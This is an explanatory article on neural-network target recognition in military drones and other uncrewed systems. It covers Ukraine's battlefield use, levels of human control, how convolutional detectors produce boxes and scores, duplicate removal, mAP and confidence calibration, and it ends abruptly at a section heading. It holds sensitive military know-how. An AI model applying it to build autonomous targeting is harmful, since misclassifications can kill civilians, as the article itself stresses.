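# Neural-Network Target Classification in Uncrewed Systems: Confidence Thresholds and Pre-Set Actions

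## Uncrewed systems, target recognition and the chain from camera to action

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no person aboard. A remote operator or its own software steers it, or the two share the work. Most people call the flying ones drones. Many uncrewed systems carry a camera, and a growing number also carry a small computer that runs an object detector. The detector is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. For each object it finds in an image, it outputs a box around the object, a class label such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The military term for finding and naming objects in sensor data is automatic target recognition (ATR).

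After a detection, the system does what people have set it up in advance to do. It may only draw a box on an operator's screen, or it may also steer a weapon into whatever is in the box. In the second case, no person has chosen that particular target.

The war in Ukraine has made uncrewed systems ordinary equipment. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukrainian forces began buying drones with AI functions that year, and the 10,000 they bought were about half a percent of the total. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 front-line missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position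 using only drones and ground robots*. Uncrewed systems are not necessarily autonomous. When Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi in December 2024 with robots and drones and no infantry, people still controlled the machines remotely.

### Why recognition moves on board

Remote control needs a radio link, and both armies in Ukraine jam these links heavily. A drone whose onboard computer can recognise an object can finish its approach after the operator loses the video feed. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a Norwegian report on how jamming is driving the use of AI drones, wrote that in mid-2026 pilots usually still flew by hand, while a neural network recognised the object and steered the last stretch. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an arrangement with less operator control, in which the operator brings the drone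 to an area and the drone searches there by itself if it loses contact.

CSIS's interviewees, some of whom sell the equipment, put the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20% for manually flown drones and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation, so one or two autonomous drones could do the work of eight or nine manual ones. These figures measure steering, mostly towards targets that a person had already picked. They are good evidence that guidance that works despite jamming is worth having, but very little evidence of how often the systems recognize targets correctly.

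Armies are also short of people. Russia outnumbers Ukraine, and CSIS found wide agreement among Ukrainian officers and industry that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat wherever possible. Operators tire and lose focus. Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, far more than analysts can review. Automation also shortens training. A soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

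Speed matters most in defence against other drones. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones*, the Pentagon has asked companies for recognition software that can tell drones from birds faster than a human operator can. The software would first be used for the remotely operated gun turrets on the Pentagon's vehicles.

Small aircraft can spare little electricity for computing, which limits the recognition software they can run on board. On the smallest class of military drone, the payload's computer typically runs on single-digit watts, according to *Semantically Aware ISR*, a research call from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced projects agency. Large models that handle both images and language do not fit within that limit, so Ukrainian developers train small models for narrow jobs instead. US Special Operations Command wants vision models for all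 its uncrewed systems, including for "communication-denied environments", according to a notice carried by Soldier Systems. The problem statement for that call, UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), opens by stating that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and results in missed or wrongly classified objects. The command has some reason to emphasize these faults because it is asking for something better, but it has no reason to invent them.

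### The chain, with a cat flap

Engineers often describe an autonomous machine as a loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) applies that description to weapons. The loop has a few more steps when the machine uses a camera and a detector. A cat flap with a small camera, which should unlock for a cat and stay shut for anything else, has all of these steps.

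Before anyone can sell the flap, a developer has to train its detector. People collect thousands of pictures, draw a box around each animal and label it with its class, here "cat" or "dog". These classes are the only categories the detector can output. Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its boxes and labels come close to the ones people made. Finally, the developer tests the detector on pictures not used in training, since a network can do well on familiar images and badly on new ones.

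Military developers follow the same routine. CSIS describes how a team at Ukraine's defence ministry, with help from volunteers and companies, labelled drone footage under common rules and kept a separate validation set. For a given tank, the validation set includes pictures of it in other colours, in bushes and under netting.

In use, the chain runs like this:

1. The camera delivers an image, one of perhaps thirty a second.
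2. The detector finds an object and draws a box around it.
3. It attaches a label and a score, say "cat", 0.92.
4. The software compares the score with the confidence threshold, the value above which it treats a detection as real. Suppose the maker chose 0.80.
5. Since 0.92 is higher, the software carries out the pre-set action and the latch opens.

Most systems also track each object from one image to the next, so they count a moving animal or vehicle once rather than once per image.

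The flap can go wrong in two ways. It can let a fox into the kitchen at dusk, because the detector has no class for foxes and labels the roughly similar outline "cat" with a score of 0.85. This is a false positive, a detection of something that is not there or is another thing. The flap can also keep out the household's own cat, which scores only 0.60 when it is wet and half hidden by a flowerpot. This is a false negative, a failure to detect something that is there.

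The five steps do not guarantee that a score of 0.92 means a 92% chance that the animal is a cat. The ICRC raises the same difficulty with a self-driving car whose software identifies an object as "89% stop sign", where it is unclear what the figure implies about reliability or how high it would have to be.

The first four steps don't depend on what the fifth one does. The latch could be a camera shutter or a message to the owner's phone, and many military systems stop at that sort of action. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone, can zoom in on listed types of object and relay the images to its operators. Another American machine patrols warehouses and raises the alarm over intruders. The American manufacturer Skydio first developed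 its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and its drones now look for vehicles in Ukraine.

The harm from a classification error depends on the pre-set action. A false positive wastes a little storage if the system is set to film, but one with the same label and score can kill the people in a minibus if the system is set to attack. Switching from filming to attacking can take little engineering. The ICRC warned that a software upgrade might be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

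An alert can also do harm, because somebody may act on it in a hurry. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack with notes on the real technology, an analyst gets three minutes to review the evidence behind a software-generated risk score. Object recognition later labels some figures in a drone feed as military-aged males and their loads as crates, and the analyst recommends a strike. The software only supplies information throughout the story.

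### Who acts, and who can stop it

Systems whose last step is the use of force are usually grouped by what a person does between detection and attack. Human Rights Watch proposed the common terms for these groups in 2012, and SIPRI's survey uses them.

| Arrangement | Usual name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Human in the loop | The weapon fires only on a human command |
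| A person watches and can stop it | Human on the loop | The weapon can fire without a command, and the operator can override it |
| No person acts after activation | Human out of the loop | The weapon selects and attacks without further human input |

In 2017, SIPRI found 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to attack. Another 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement. Most of these protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under supervision, and crews switched to the autonomous mode when an attack left too little time for a human response. SIPRI could not establish whether 31 others could attack by themselves, and the remaining 24 were almost all unarmed. Few of the 154 systems resembled a cheap drone searching farmland for vehicles.

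The term "autonomous weapon system" applies to more than the systems in the bottom row of the table. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI uses it to mean a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A supervised weapon also fits this description, because a person who only watches has not chosen the target.

Supervision is also the arrangement that jamming threatens most directly. According to the ICRC, a supervisor must have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a means of doing so, which for a remote machine is a communication link. Yet militaries put recognition on board largely because they expect to lose that link. A drone may therefore take off under supervision and arrive without it, so its place in the table can change during a flight. After the link fails, the drone's actions depend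 on instructions that someone gave before launch. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting.

Autonomous targeting has developed quickly. In early 2025, CSIS wrote that full autonomy was absent from the Ukrainian battlefield. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in January 2026 a drone on a Swedish test range ranked several objects, selected an armoured vehicle and struck it while a pilot stood by without intervening. A later CSIS analysis, summarised in Finnish in Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos*, concluded that Russia may already have fielded fully autonomous drones. Ukrainian examiners had found some drones with no parts for remote control but enough computing power to select targets.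 By August, Ukraine had documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Such drones are still unusual compared with the hand-flown ones that Valle describes.

### From stored signatures to learned detectors

Target recognition is much older than neural networks in drones. A Lockheed Martin paper, *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), traces it to the search for enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. SIPRI dates the software to the 1970s and explains that it checked whether a sensor reading matched any signature in a stored library. Shape and height might identify a tank, and sound might identify a submarine. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues,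 2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, describes early detectors that raised or lowered their threshold with the background clutter to keep the false-alarm rate steady. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed a three-stage system that discarded empty background, separated real targets from clutter, and then identified each target. Experts chose by hand the features used at every stage. Such systems did well in good weather against a plain background, but their false detections rose steeply in bad weather or against a more complex background.

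During the 2010s researchers began to use networks that learn features from data. Convolutional neural networks, which search an image for patterns by sliding small grids of learned numbers across it, soon did very well on the standard collections of radar images. Weapons changed more slowly. In 2017 SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to the laboratory, partly because training data were scarce and often secret, and partly because nobody could predict how a learned system would react to unfamiliar input. By 2024 Ukraine was buying thousands of AI-enhanced drones, and its engineers were adapting open-source vision software to save time and money. Unfamiliar input is still a problem. Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the sensor or the target's configuration changes. Faults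 are also harder to trace than in 1993, when an engineer could point to the feature that had made a bright patch count as a tank. In a learned detector, the description of a tank is spread across a great many numbers set by training.

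## How a convolutional detector turns an image into boxes, labels and scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture holds one number for brightness, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and each pixel of a colour picture holds three, for red, green and blue. Many detectors first resize every camera frame to 640 by 640 pixels, which gives about 1.2 million numbers. The detector then computes a short list of boxes, labels and scores from these numbers, almost entirely by multiplying and adding.

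### A filter worked by hand

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers, often three by three. The program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each filter number by the pixel underneath, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

Suppose that a patch of five by five pixels shows the corner of a pale roof (brightness 50) against dark ground (brightness 10), and that the filter has −1 down its left side and 1 down its right:

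```
Image patch            Filter
10 10 10 10 10         -1  0  1
10 10 10 10 10         -1  0  1
10 10 50 50 50         -1  0  1
10 10 50 50 50
10 10 50 50 50
```

With the filter in the top left corner, its right column covers pixels of 10, 10 and 50, and its left column covers three pixels of 10. The middle column counts for nothing, so the sum is 70 − 30 = 40. One row further down it is 110 − 30 = 80, and at the bottom 150 − 30 = 120. The filter fits into the patch in nine positions, which give a new grid:

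```
 40  40   0
 80  80   0
120 120   0
```

The numbers are largest where dark changes to light along the filter's whole height. They are all zero on the right, even though the top edge of the roof runs through that part of the patch, because the brightness there does not change from left to right. This filter therefore detects only vertical edges, though it would detect horizontal ones if turned on its side.

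Programmers used to choose the numbers in a filter, but in a convolutional neural network (CNN), training sets them. A 3×3 filter for a colour image has 27 numbers, nine for each colour, and one layer may hold hundreds of filters, each producing its own grid. After each sum, the network applies another step, often replacing negative results with zero. Without that step, many layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

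Using the same filter everywhere saves a great deal of memory. The filter needs only nine numbers for a greyscale image of any size, whereas storing a separate number for every pairing of input pixel and output position would require about 168 billion for one 640-by-640 grid. Sharing the filter also means that a wheel in the corner of the picture produces much the same response as a wheel in the middle.

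### Stacked layers

The second layer applies its filters to the grids that the first layer produced, so one number in the second layer depends on a patch of five by five pixels in the original image, and one in the third layer on seven by seven. Networks also shrink the grids, for instance by moving the filter two pixels at a time, so after a few dozen layers a single number can depend on most of the picture. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a wheel or a gun barrel. Nobody assigns these roles, and many filters in the later layers can't be described so simply.

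Shrinking the grids loses fine detail. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector in the fast YOLO ("you only look once") family. Its network ends with three grids, whose cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. A 640 × 640-pixel image therefore has 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 locations. An object narrower than 8 pixels may contain no cell's centre, and in earlier versions the network then learned nothing from it during training. The new version treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when it matches objects to cells. In a test on an earlier YOLO model, this raised the accuracy score for small objects only from 29.0 to 29.6, compared with roughly 64 for large ones. A car seen from a drone at some height can easily be a small object.

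### From features to boxes

The last part of the network, called the head, turns the final grids into detections. At each of the 8,400 locations it computes four numbers that define a box, plus one raw number for every class. COCO, the public collection of everyday photographs on which most researchers compare detectors, has 80 classes, so the head produces 84 × 8,400, or about 700,000, numbers per image. Nearly all of them are for locations with nothing of interest, and the filtering that follows leaves only a few detections. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes each remaining box by its centre, width and height.

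A detector that computes everything in one pass like this is called a one-stage detector. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. For years, two-stage detectors were more accurate but slower. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux et al., 2025) reports that modern designs have improved in both speed and accuracy, so a fast detector is no longer necessarily inaccurate.

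A one-stage detector scores thousands of locations in an image. If only five contain a vehicle, it can do well in training by learning to output "nothing here". RetinaNet, an influential one-stage detector from 2017, addressed this problem by giving less weight in training to background that the network already classified easily.

### From raw outputs to scores

The raw numbers for the classes can be negative or well above 1, so the detector converts them into scores between 0 and 1. The two common ways of doing this can give very different results.

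Softmax produces class scores that add up to 1, so one score can rise only if another falls. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the total. For example, if the raw outputs are 6 for "tank", 4 for "truck" and 3 for "bus", the powers are about 403.4, 54.6 and 20.1. These add up to 478.1, so the score for "tank" is 403.4 / 478.1, or about 0.84. A sigmoid converts each raw output *z* to a score separately, as 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

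| Class | Raw output | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | 0.844 | 0.998 |
| Truck | 4 | 0.114 | 0.982 |
| Bus | 3 | 0.042 | 0.953 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 2.933 |

Subtracting 6 from each raw output, as might happen with a much fainter picture, leaves 0, −2 and −3. The softmax scores do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs, so "tank" still gets 0.84. The sigmoid scores fall to 0.50, 0.12 and 0.05. A softmax score thus measures how far one class is ahead of the others on the list, and it can be high even when the evidence for every class is weak. Two-stage detectors usually limit this problem by adding "background" to the list as a class.

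Many one-stage detectors, including YOLO26, use sigmoids. A weakness of sigmoids is that two classes can both score high for the same box, as "tank" and "truck" do in the table, each above 0.98. The software usually keeps only the highest score, so an operator's screen would show "tank, 0.998" without indicating that "truck" scored almost as high. Both functions only rescale the raw outputs, and neither gives the probability that a label is correct.

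### Overlap and duplicate boxes

Engineers measure how well two boxes agree with intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a detector places a box of 100 by 100 pixels 5 pixels too far to the right, the IoU with the true box is 9,500 / 10,500, or 0.90. The same error with a box of 10 by 10 pixels gives 50 / 150, or 0.33, which counts as a miss in most tests.

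Detectors also need IoU to clear away duplicates. Several neighbouring locations usually respond to the same object, and Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, trace this to training. Developers reward several locations for finding each object, because that gives the network more positive examples to learn from and makes it more accurate. The surplus boxes then have to go. The standard method, non-maximum suppression (NMS), works like this:

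1. Take the box with the highest score and keep it.
2. Delete every other box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a set limit.
3. Repeat with the highest-scoring box that remains, until none are left.

Suppose a detector returns three "truck" boxes, A with a score of 0.92, B with 0.88 and C with 0.75. B overlaps A with an IoU of 0.7, C overlaps A with an IoU of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. The program keeps A and C and deletes B. B is usually a duplicate of A, but it may be a second truck parked close behind the first, in which case the program has deleted a correct, high-scoring detection. A variant called soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. With a typical setting, B would drop from 0.88 to about 0.33, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 would still remove it. With either method, whether a detection is kept depends on nearby detections as well as on the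 object itself.

Some newer detectors skip this step because their developers train the network to give one box per object. YOLO26 does this by default and returns at most 300 detections per image, with a loss of 0.6 to 0.8 points on the usual 100-point accuracy scale. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026), a fish-farming study that ran detectors on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, found YOLO26 considerably faster than older versions. However, its two smallest models needed about 2.5 times as many labelled images as YOLOv8 to pass the same accuracy mark. For a military developer with few pictures of a given vehicle, the need for more images could outweigh the gain in speed.

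### What a label can name

The head computes one raw number for each class on its list and none for anything else, which is why the cat flap's detector could not output "fox". COCO's list includes "car", "truck" and "bus" but not "tank", so a detector trained only on COCO may miss a tank or label it "truck", even in a clear picture. To add a class, a developer has to retrain the network with labelled pictures of it.

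Open-vocabulary detectors loosen this restriction. The user types words, and the network compares the features of each region with a numerical encoding of those words. Robinson and colleagues report that such detectors do very well on common things like cars, trucks and pedestrians but struggle with classes and kinds of image that were rare in their training. Many are also slow. Robinson and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds per image for Grounding DINO, a well-known example, against 2.3 milliseconds for their own smallest closed-list model on the same type of graphics card, although Grounding DINO ran without the acceleration software that the other model used. Jocher and colleagues describe a smaller open-vocabulary detector, a version of YOLO with 3.9 million parameters (the numbers set during training), few enough for modest hardware. It scores 24.7 out of 100 on LVIS, a benchmark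 with more than a thousand classes.

A label describes how a thing looks, even when someone types in the word, because training links patterns of pixels to words. "Truck" fits a lorry carrying grain, shells or fleeing villagers.

Some researchers do train networks to classify allegiance. For *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025) labelled all 497 of their pictures of Western-made armoured vehicles "friend" and 569 pictures of Warsaw Pact types "foe". They retrained eight ready-made image classifiers, networks that label a whole picture without drawing boxes. The best one labelled 91% of the test pictures correctly. This was probably 29 out of only 32 pictures, since every test accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/32. On the larger set used for checking during training, the same network reached 85%. Parrish and colleagues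 consider such accuracy too low for many combat situations and put the minimum at 95% wherever the rules require positive identification of an enemy.

More pictures might well raise the accuracy above 95%, but they would not fix the labels, because the two folders separate vehicles by where they were designed. Russia and Ukraine both fight with T-72 tanks, and even a classifier that made no labelling errors would call every one of them "foe". Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that each side's vehicles had distinct silhouettes during the Cold War, but that arms sales have since spread the same types around the world. A classifier with only these two labels would also have to assign one of them to a picture of a tractor.

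The pixels show even less about a vehicle's use or its crew's intent. An abandoned tank can look just like one that is about to fire. Developers can add a class for a visible sign, such as a red cross on a roof, and the network may learn to find it. But a person has to infer from other information whether the vehicle is really serving as an ambulance.

### Mean average precision

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a single number computed from precision and recall. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A detection is correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box by at least a set IoU. Each real object can be matched only once, so a duplicate detection counts as an error.

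Suppose a set of test pictures contains four trucks and a detector returns five "truck" boxes. The tester sorts the boxes by score and works down the list.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | No | 60% | 75% |

Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall. Under COCO's rule, the tester finds the best precision at or above each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, then averages these values. Here the precision is 100% up to a recall of 50%, then 75% up to a recall of 75%, and zero after that, because the detector never found the fourth truck. The average is 0.69. The tester repeats this for every class and takes the mean. The stricter version, which COCO uses, also averages over ten overlap requirements,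 from an IoU of 0.50 to 0.95. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

The strict and lenient versions of mAP can give very different scores. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (Asad, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compares six detectors trained to find apples in orchard photographs. The best one found nearly all the apples but drew many of the boxes loosely, so its mAP was 0.96 when an IoU of 0.5 was enough, but only 0.61 under the strict average.

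Average precision thus sums up the whole list, from the most confident detection to the least, but a system in use keeps only the detections above one confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the truck detector has a precision of 100% but misses half the trucks. At 0.5, it finds three trucks out of four, and one detection in four is false. Its average precision is 0.69 in both cases. *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* (2016) notes that in any real application the detector "must make hard decisions at some fixed threshold". *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that average precision gives no guidance on which threshold to choose.

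Average precision depends on the order of the scores but not on their size. Halving every score in the table leaves the average precision at 0.69, but a threshold of 0.5 then rejects everything. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) states more generally that any change to a class's scores that preserves their order leaves its average precision the same. Two detectors with equal mAP may therefore behave quite differently at the same threshold.

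In the apple study, two of the detectors, YOLO11n and RT-DETR-L, were almost level under the strict average, at 0.607 and 0.601. Asad and colleagues then removed boxes scoring below 0.05 from all six lists. RT-DETR-L found 97% of the 1,511 apples in the validation pictures, but its precision was only 22%, so it produced about 5,000 false boxes and fewer than 1,500 correct ones. A threshold of 0.05 is very low, and a higher one would have removed many of the false boxes. Still, nobody could have predicted so many of them from a mAP of 0.601.

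Some proposed measures do depend on the threshold. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) defines an error that adds up false detections, missed objects and the misplacement of correct boxes, then divides the total by the number of correct, false and missed detections. If the correct boxes in the truck example fit perfectly, the error is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.4 at 0.5, and 0.5 again at 0.2. However, this measure counts a false detection and a missed object as equally bad, which few users of a weapon would accept.

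Moving cameras complicate the count further. A drone that circles one truck for ten seconds may record 300 nearly identical images, and a detector that finds the truck in all of them has still found one truck. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, therefore proposes reporting recall per encounter with an object as well as the usual measures.

### Small detectors in 2025 and 2026

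Convolution works on a small neighbourhood at a time. Attention, the main operation in language models, relates every location in a grid to every other location, so it can combine the features of a half-hidden vehicle directly with those of the road it stands on. That takes much more computing. Enlarging a grid from 40 by 40 cells to 80 by 80 raises the number of locations from 1,600 to 6,400, which quadruples the work of a convolution, but it raises the number of pairs sixteenfold, from about 2.6 million to about 41 million.

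Fast detectors use attention to different degrees. YOLO26 is still mostly convolutional but has one additional attention layer, which raised mAP by 0.2 points in its designers' test. *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) builds a YOLO detector around attention. To stay fast, it divides each grid into four areas and computes attention only within each area, which cuts the attention computation to a quarter. RF-DETR goes furthest and replaces the convolutional feature layers with a large attention network already trained on a vast number of images. Like other detectors in the DETR ("detection transformer") family, it starts from a fixed number of "queries", up to 300 in its case. The network refines each query by attention until it yields one object or none, so there are no duplicates to remove.

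The table gives published results on COCO, with the strict mAP out of 100 and times for an Nvidia T4, a data-centre graphics card. The first and fourth rows come from *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025), which presents a range of very small detectors. The bottom two rows show the largest models for comparison.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | mAP on COCO | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
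| DEIMv2-Atto | 0.5 | 23.8 | not given |
| YOLO26n | 2.4 | 40.9 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv12-N | 2.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| DEIMv2-Nano | 3.6 | 43.0 | not given |
| RF-DETR nano | 30.5 | 48.0 | 2.3 |
| YOLO26x | 55.7 | 57.5 | 11.8 |
| RF-DETR 2XL | 126.9 | 60.1 | 17.2 |

Although both are labelled "nano", RF-DETR's model has almost thirteen times as many parameters as YOLO26's, which explains part of its lead. A small drone would not match the T4's times, because a T4 can draw 70 watts and the payload computer on the smallest military drones has less than ten. On an ordinary server processor without a graphics card, YOLO26n takes 39 milliseconds per image, slightly too long to process thirty images a second, and YOLO26x takes more than half a second.

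The hardware may also rule out a design. *TriCCOT* (2026) compared detectors for use on board spacecraft. RT-DETR, an attention-based detector, was the most accurate, and the attention-based models lost the least accuracy on degraded images. But the team also needed a network that would run on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, and the best of those reached a lenient mAP of only 25.3 on real unprocessed images. Jocher and colleagues likewise argue that attention-based detectors are harder to move from one type of chip to another. They work for Ultralytics, which makes YOLO26, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the spacecraft results are consistent with it.

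Rival developers' comparisons need some care. Jocher and colleagues claim that YOLO26 is the most accurate fast detector at medium size and above. They list their medium model at 53.1 and the medium model of D-FINE, a DETR-type rival, at 52.3. Robinson and colleagues measured 55.0 for a version of D-FINE's medium model that, like YOLO26, had extra training on a second large image collection. The claim by Jocher and colleagues also leaves out the smallest size, where D-FINE and DEIMv2 both score above YOLO26n with somewhat larger networks.

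A published score may not hold for the version of the network that runs on board. To save time and memory, developers often convert a trained network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Robinson and colleagues, some of whom work for the vision company Roboflow, re-tested the medium YOLO11, whose published mAP is 51.5. They got 49.7 with 32-bit numbers, probably because the published test used a different form of duplicate removal, and 48.3 after conversion to 16 bits. The score of D-FINE's medium model fell from 55.1 to 0.5 when they first converted it, but recovered after they changed a setting in the export software. They recommend measuring speed and accuracy on the same converted file, since some papers report the 16-bit version's speed with the 32-bit version's accuracy.

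COCO consists of everyday photographs, mostly taken from ground level, and developers have tuned detectors to it for years. Robinson and colleagues also tested detectors on 100 smaller image collections from many fields, retraining each detector on each collection. The medium D-FINE led RT-DETR, the older design it derives from, by six points on COCO but by only one point across the 100 collections. With the lenient overlap rule, RT-DETR was very slightly ahead across those collections.

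## Whether a confidence score is a probability of being right

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a detector's score of 0.9 is a probability of being right, at least in the sense of a long-run frequency, if about 90% of the detections with that score are correct. Otherwise, the score may still help to rank detections, but it does not give the chance that any of them is correct. Most detectors are poorly calibrated after training. A simple correction often removes most of the error, as long as new images are similar to those used to fit the correction.

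### A definition for classifiers and one for detectors

For a classifier, perfect calibration means

P(label is correct | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, set a stricter standard that requires the scores of all classes to be right, not only the highest. If a detector gives "pedestrian" 0.6 and "e-scooter rider" 0.4, then 40% of such cases should be e-scooter riders. Huseljic and colleagues found that detectors often look well calibrated on the highest score while their other scores are unreliable.

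For a detector, Küppers and colleagues require both the label and the box to match a real object, as in average precision. With *M* = 1 for such a match, a perfectly calibrated detector satisfies

P(*M* = 1 | score = *p*, label = *y*, box = *r*) = *p*

for every score *p*, class *y* and box *r*, where *r* gives the position and size of the box. The equation has to hold for small trucks at the edge of the picture as well as for large buses in the middle. A detector that scores trucks too high and buses too low by the same amount does not satisfy it, even if the two errors cancel out on average.

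The measured gap between confidence score and precision depends on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. When Küppers and colleagues raised the required overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) from 0.6 to 0.75, the average gap for Faster R-CNN rose from 19 to 32 points because fewer of the same detector's boxes counted as correct.

The required overlap matters a great deal for drones, because they often film people from far away. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared pictures taken from heights of 60 to 130 metres, in which a typical person filled a box of 12 by 19 pixels and the smallest people filled only about 4 by 12. For a person that small, a box two pixels too far to the side and one pixel too low has an IoU of 0.30. Zhang and Su also tried a measure based on the distance between the boxes, which accepted 84% of the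 detections near a person that had failed the usual IoU limit of 0.5. But this measure accepts any box of the right size whose centre lies within about 11 pixels of the true centre, so a box that lies entirely beside a person 4 pixels wide can still pass. That could be acceptable for counting people on a beach, but not for identifying which of two neighbours the box refers to.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, propose that the score should instead equal the expected overlap, so that a score of 0.8 predicts an IoU of 0.8. This aim can conflict with matching the score to the share of correct detections. When they adjusted the scores of D-DETR, an attention-based detector, to match that share, the mismatch fell from 12.8 to 0.9 points, but the error under a measure that also takes overlap into account rose from 13.2 to 16.3.

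### A reliability table

To measure calibration, a tester runs the detector on labelled pictures, groups the detections into score ranges called bins, and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct detections. The table shows an invented result for 2,000 detections.

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 700 | 70% | 20 points |
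| 0.6 to 0.8 | 600 | 0.70 | 360 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 50% | 0 points |

In the top row, 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 700 are correct, which leaves a gap of 20 points. The detector is overconfident there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |share correct − average score|

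Here it is (1,000 × 20 + 600 × 10 + 400 × 0) / 2,000, or 13 points.

The detection version, D-ECE, uses precision as the share correct and can group detections by box position and size as well as by score. Dividing score, width and height into eight ranges each gives 512 bins, many with hardly any detections. Küppers and colleagues left out bins with fewer than eight detections.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that a low ECE can hide large gaps in sparse bins when the gaps in crowded bins are small. If 9,900 detections have a gap of 1 point and another 100 have a gap of 60, the ECE is only 1.6 points. With detectors, the lowest-confidence bins are usually the most crowded, because detectors produce so many boxes with scores near zero, a drawback noted in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Nearly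 all of these boxes are wrong, as their scores suggest, so their gaps are small and lower the average.

Testers can instead choose the bins so that each contains the same number of detections, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) does. They can also drop low-scoring boxes before measuring, but then the result depends on the cut-off. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN was the worst calibrated with a cut-off of 0.30 and the best with 0.70. Picking the cut-off that gives the lowest ECE does not help because, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), this tends to leave only a tiny set of very high-scoring detections.

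### Missed objects have no score

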